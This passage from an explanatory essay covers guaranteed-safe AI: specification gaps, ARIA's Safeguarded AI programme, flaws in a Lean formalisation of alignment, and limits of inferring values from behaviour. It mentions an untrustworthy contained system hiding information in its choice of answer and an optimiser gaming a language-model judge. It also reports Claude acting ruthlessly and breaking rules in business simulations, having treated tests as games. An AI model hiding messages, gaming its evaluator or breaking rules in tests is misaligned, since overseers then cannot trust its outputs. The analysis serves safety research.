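One answer to the critics is to specify less. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted area, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make *certain* pathogens. The last is far more modest than the proposal Hatfield-Dodds attacks. A regulator could write a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that the machine's software rejects everything on it. They would not have to predict what any sequence does to a human body. This leaves a large and visible specification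 gap, because the proof doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

Specifying the whole system instead of a part can also help. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but engineers can define the minimum distance between a car and a person. The difficulty is then in building the world model, which has to include how often the camera misses people.

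For broader harms, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, each with a probability of being the right one. Suppose the designers of a care robot are unsure what counts as harm. They give a 70% probability to "physical injury", 25% to "injury or severe distress" and 5% to "injury, severe distress or loss of privacy". A verifier could then assess three plans, none of which injures the patient:

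| Plan | Injury only (70%) | Injury or distress (25%) | Injury, distress or privacy (5%) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain a distressed patient | Acceptable | Harm | Harm | 30% |
| Film the patient secretly | Acceptable | Acceptable | Harm | 5% |
| Lie to the patient | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | 0% |

If the designers allow at most a 1% probability of harm, the robot is not allowed to restrain or film the patient, although the most likely definition permits both. Using all three definitions is therefore better than picking one, but the robot is still allowed to lie because none of them mentions deception. Uncertainty about the definition protects people only against errors that somebody anticipated, and the percentages are also part of the specification.

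AI systems could help fill such holes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them propose and criticise specifications, and look for cases where two candidates give different results. For the care robot, a useful case would be one that all three definitions allow but most people would not, and only people can confirm that an AI system has found one.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

David Dalrymple set out to test these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs it, and Dalrymple has become an adviser.

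ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme had also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

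According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. It invited proposals for verifying security-critical software and for attacking the results, and it expects to fund a small number. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

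Cybersecurity has precedents that drones lack. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Specifications in cybersecurity are also relatively clear. For example, "No message gets through unless its sender holds the key" is short, and almost everyone who runs a power grid would agree with it. The change of direction therefore brings ARIA's programme closer to its critics, though ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to any difficulty with specifying values.

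In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers use inside a containment vessel. The contained system produces a piece of software, perhaps with small neural networks that each do one job, and proves that it meets a specification. People take the software out and use it only after that proof. The specification should preferably allow only one answer. If 1,024 answers were equally acceptable, an untrustworthy system could hide 10 bits of information in its choice among them, so the designers add tiebreakers until only one answer remains. Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind could eventually make up 5–12% of GDP, which would leave most economic activity needing some other form of assurance.

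Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit. One strand of the programme therefore studies how to find out what risks affected people will accept and how to combine their preferences. In 2025 ARIA was funding six teams in this area, with backgrounds including economics, law and philosophy.

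Combining preferences is hard even when everyone's are clear. Suppose three residents of a care home rank privacy, safety and independence:

- The first ranks privacy above safety and safety above independence.
- The second ranks safety above independence and independence above privacy.
- The third ranks independence above privacy and privacy above safety.

In a group of three people, two put privacy above safety, two put safety above independence, and two put independence above privacy. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, so the group has no single ranking for an engineer to write down.

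### Coherent preferences can be terrible ones

Mathematics can at least state what it means for preferences not to go in circles. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalises a famous theorem about this in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of an argument by computer. The theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. It uses four axioms:

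- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- *Continuity.* If p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is better than q, and another is worse.
- *Independence.* If p is better than q, then a chance α of p, with r otherwise, is better than the same chance of q, with r otherwise.

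An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it assigned each outcome a numerical utility and chose the lottery with the highest average utility. Li presents the formalisation as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. But the axioms restrict only how preferences relate to one another, so an agent with good values and an agent with exactly the opposite values can both satisfy them.

The consequence engine gives safety a severity score of 0, a collision 4 and a fall 10. These scores become utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. Reversing the sign of every utility produces an agent that ranks falls highest.

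| Lottery | Average utility | With signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| p: a certain collision | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| q: an even chance of safety or a fall | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| An even chance of p or a certain fall | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| An even chance of q or a certain fall | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The original agent prefers p to q, and still does when each comes with an even chance of a certain fall. The reversed agent prefers q to p, and it is just as consistent. Writing U for average utility, the general reason is that

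U(p mixed with r) − U(q mixed with r) = α × (U(p) − U(q))

Because α is positive, both sides have the same sign for any utilities. Li's Lean proof of independence therefore starts with an arbitrary utility function, which could be the negative of the intended one.

Any value module that gives outcomes fixed numerical utilities and ranks lotteries by their average utility passes all four tests automatically. Coherence checks therefore can't reveal faults in such a module, though they can in preferences that come from pairwise comparisons, such as the residents' votes.

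Li also writes a formal definition of an AI system whose preferences are aligned with a human's. One clause is meant to make the AI respect clear human preferences. As printed, it applies when the human likes q at least as much as every option that is no better than p, which means that the human ranks q at least as high as p. It then requires the AI to rank p at least as high as q. If the human's preferences satisfy the four axioms, an AI system can meet this condition only if it is indifferent to everything or wants the exact opposite of what the human wants.

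A second clause is meant to make the AI avoid catastrophes. It requires that for every lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the AI ranks at least as high as p. The clause rules out nothing, because q can be p itself.

Li claims to prove that reward models learned from comparisons satisfy the axioms under suitable conditions, but the printed code only assumes this. It uses the keyword `axiom`, which makes Lean accept a statement without proof. The statement covers only completeness and transitivity, and it treats a dataset as sufficient if it contains even one comparison. It is also false as printed, because the code lets a programmer give a reward model any preference relation that agrees with the data, including an incomplete one. Lean can prove anything from a false axiom.

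The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still holds, but a specification of alignment written in a rigorous formal language can look reasonable and yet require the opposite of what its writer meant. Lean checks whether conclusions follow from definitions, so a person has to check that the definitions match the intended meaning.

### The same behaviour from opposite values

If people can't write the specification reliably, a system might learn it from their behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues see three serious obstacles to this. Most kinds of data fit many different reward functions, even when the data are unlimited. Learned reward functions also depend heavily on assumptions about how people choose (they cite Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018, among others). Finally, people usually can't interpret the resulting reward model.

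The dependence on assumptions about how people choose is worse than it may sound. Behaviour depends on both a person's values and their way of choosing, and only the result is visible. Suppose somebody always takes the stairs carefully and never falls. Three explanations fit:

| Way of choosing | Values | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Falling is bad | Careful |
| Picks the worst option | Falling is good | Careful |
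| Follows a fixed habit | Could be anything | Careful |

More observations of a person's behaviour would not settle what they value, because different values can produce the same behaviour. Let π(s) be what the person would do in any situation s, and define a reward function R that gives 1 for that action and 0 for every other. An agent that always maximises R does what the person does. So does an agent that always minimises −R, and so does one that copies π and wants nothing. A robot that took −R to be the person's values and competently maximised it would always do something the person would not, such as pushing people down the stairs.

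Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't work here either. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour is a million bits long. Each of the three explanations built from π consists of that program plus perhaps 100 bits to describe the values and the way of choosing. The true explanation, with the person's real values and real mistakes, must also reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. It can therefore be only slightly shorter than the three built from π, and it may be much longer.

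Inferring people's values from their behaviour requires an assumption that behaviour cannot confirm. The Bradley-Terry formula behind most reward models assumes that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. If people consistently chose the answer they considered worse, the formula would fit the data equally well, and the reward model would learn the reverse of their values. Another possible assumption is that people usually mean what they say about what they want. Speech is also behaviour, so making this assumption means trusting some behaviour more than the rest.

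Few people would object to these assumptions in general, and they are enough to exclude a complete reversal. Partial reversals are harder to exclude. For example, a smoker might buy a packet every day and say every day that she wants to stop. A robot that infers her values from her purchases will fetch cigarettes, while one that relies on what she says may hide them. However long the robot watches her, her behaviour doesn't determine whether her purchases or her words are the mistake.

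Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the human and the AI system as two players with the same reward function. Only the human knows that function, so the AI system does best by asking, watching and accepting correction. It therefore has a reason to keep listening to the smoker. It still needs a model of how her behaviour relates to her preferences, and the guarantee that it benefits her depends on how accurate that model is.

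### Whether values fit in a small module

Even a perfect method of learning values would need somewhere to store them. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that human values are complex, meaning that no short formula captures them. Many considerations matter and have exceptions, and leaving one out can be disastrous if a planner then sacrifices it for the others.

A specification of values gets much larger when it has to account for how facts interact. Suppose a module reads 100 yes-or-no facts about an outcome. If each fact matters separately, 100 weights are enough. But the effect of one fact can depend on others. Cutting somebody with a knife is usually terrible, but it is often good if a surgeon does it with the patient's consent. To allow for every combination of up to three facts, the module needs 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,750 weights. A table of every combination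 of all 100 facts would need 2^100, or about 10^30, entries.

At two bytes each, 166,750 weights take about a third of a megabyte, so this much complexity would not rule out a small module. The obstacle is knowing what the weights should be and whether the 100 facts are the right ones.

Large language models may already hold much of that knowledge. In the podcast interview, Dalrymple claims that AI systems are "more capable now than the average human" at deciding whether they should do something. He thinks that learning from human writing gives models a sense of good and evil, and that some training methods strengthen it. He has asked each new generation of models searching questions since GPT-2, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were the first to answer well.

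Dalrymple's evidence is personal, and he admits he can't pass it on to anyone else. He also considers two later versions of Claude Opus a step backwards, so good judgement in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had the AI model Fable 5 write an introduction, which raises the further problem that Dalrymple's impressions would be the same if the models had only learned to imitate what wise-sounding people approve of. This is the difference between Christiano and colleagues' direct translator and human simulator, applied to ethics.

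Claude's behaviour also provides contrary evidence. The Cognitive Revolution mentions that it acted ruthlessly in business simulations by Andon Labs. Dalrymple blames a training method that taught it to treat tests as games in which breaking the rules is fine. If he is right, the model may judge well but act badly. That would matter less for a value module, which only has to judge, as long as it doesn't also treat the planner's questions as a game.

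Human values may be too complex for anyone to write down, yet a large network may have learned them from billions of examples. If so, the value module has to be that network or consult it. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools. A model with four billion has about 300,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and there is also no specification of good judgement to verify it against.

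A designer could keep the module small by having it query the language model about whether a plan hurts anyone and then apply fixed rules to the answer, as in a level 4 specification. An engineer could prove that the rules treat every answer correctly, but not that the answers are right. An optimiser could then score higher by finding plans that the language model misclassifies.

Alternatively, the language model could propose all 166,750 of the small module's weights and people could check them, which comes close to level 5. At one minute per weight, this would take about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. That is feasible, and separate teams could repeat the check to see where they disagree. However, the checkers would judge one combination of facts at a time, while the planner would search for outcomes in which the weights add up to something none of the checkers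 intended.
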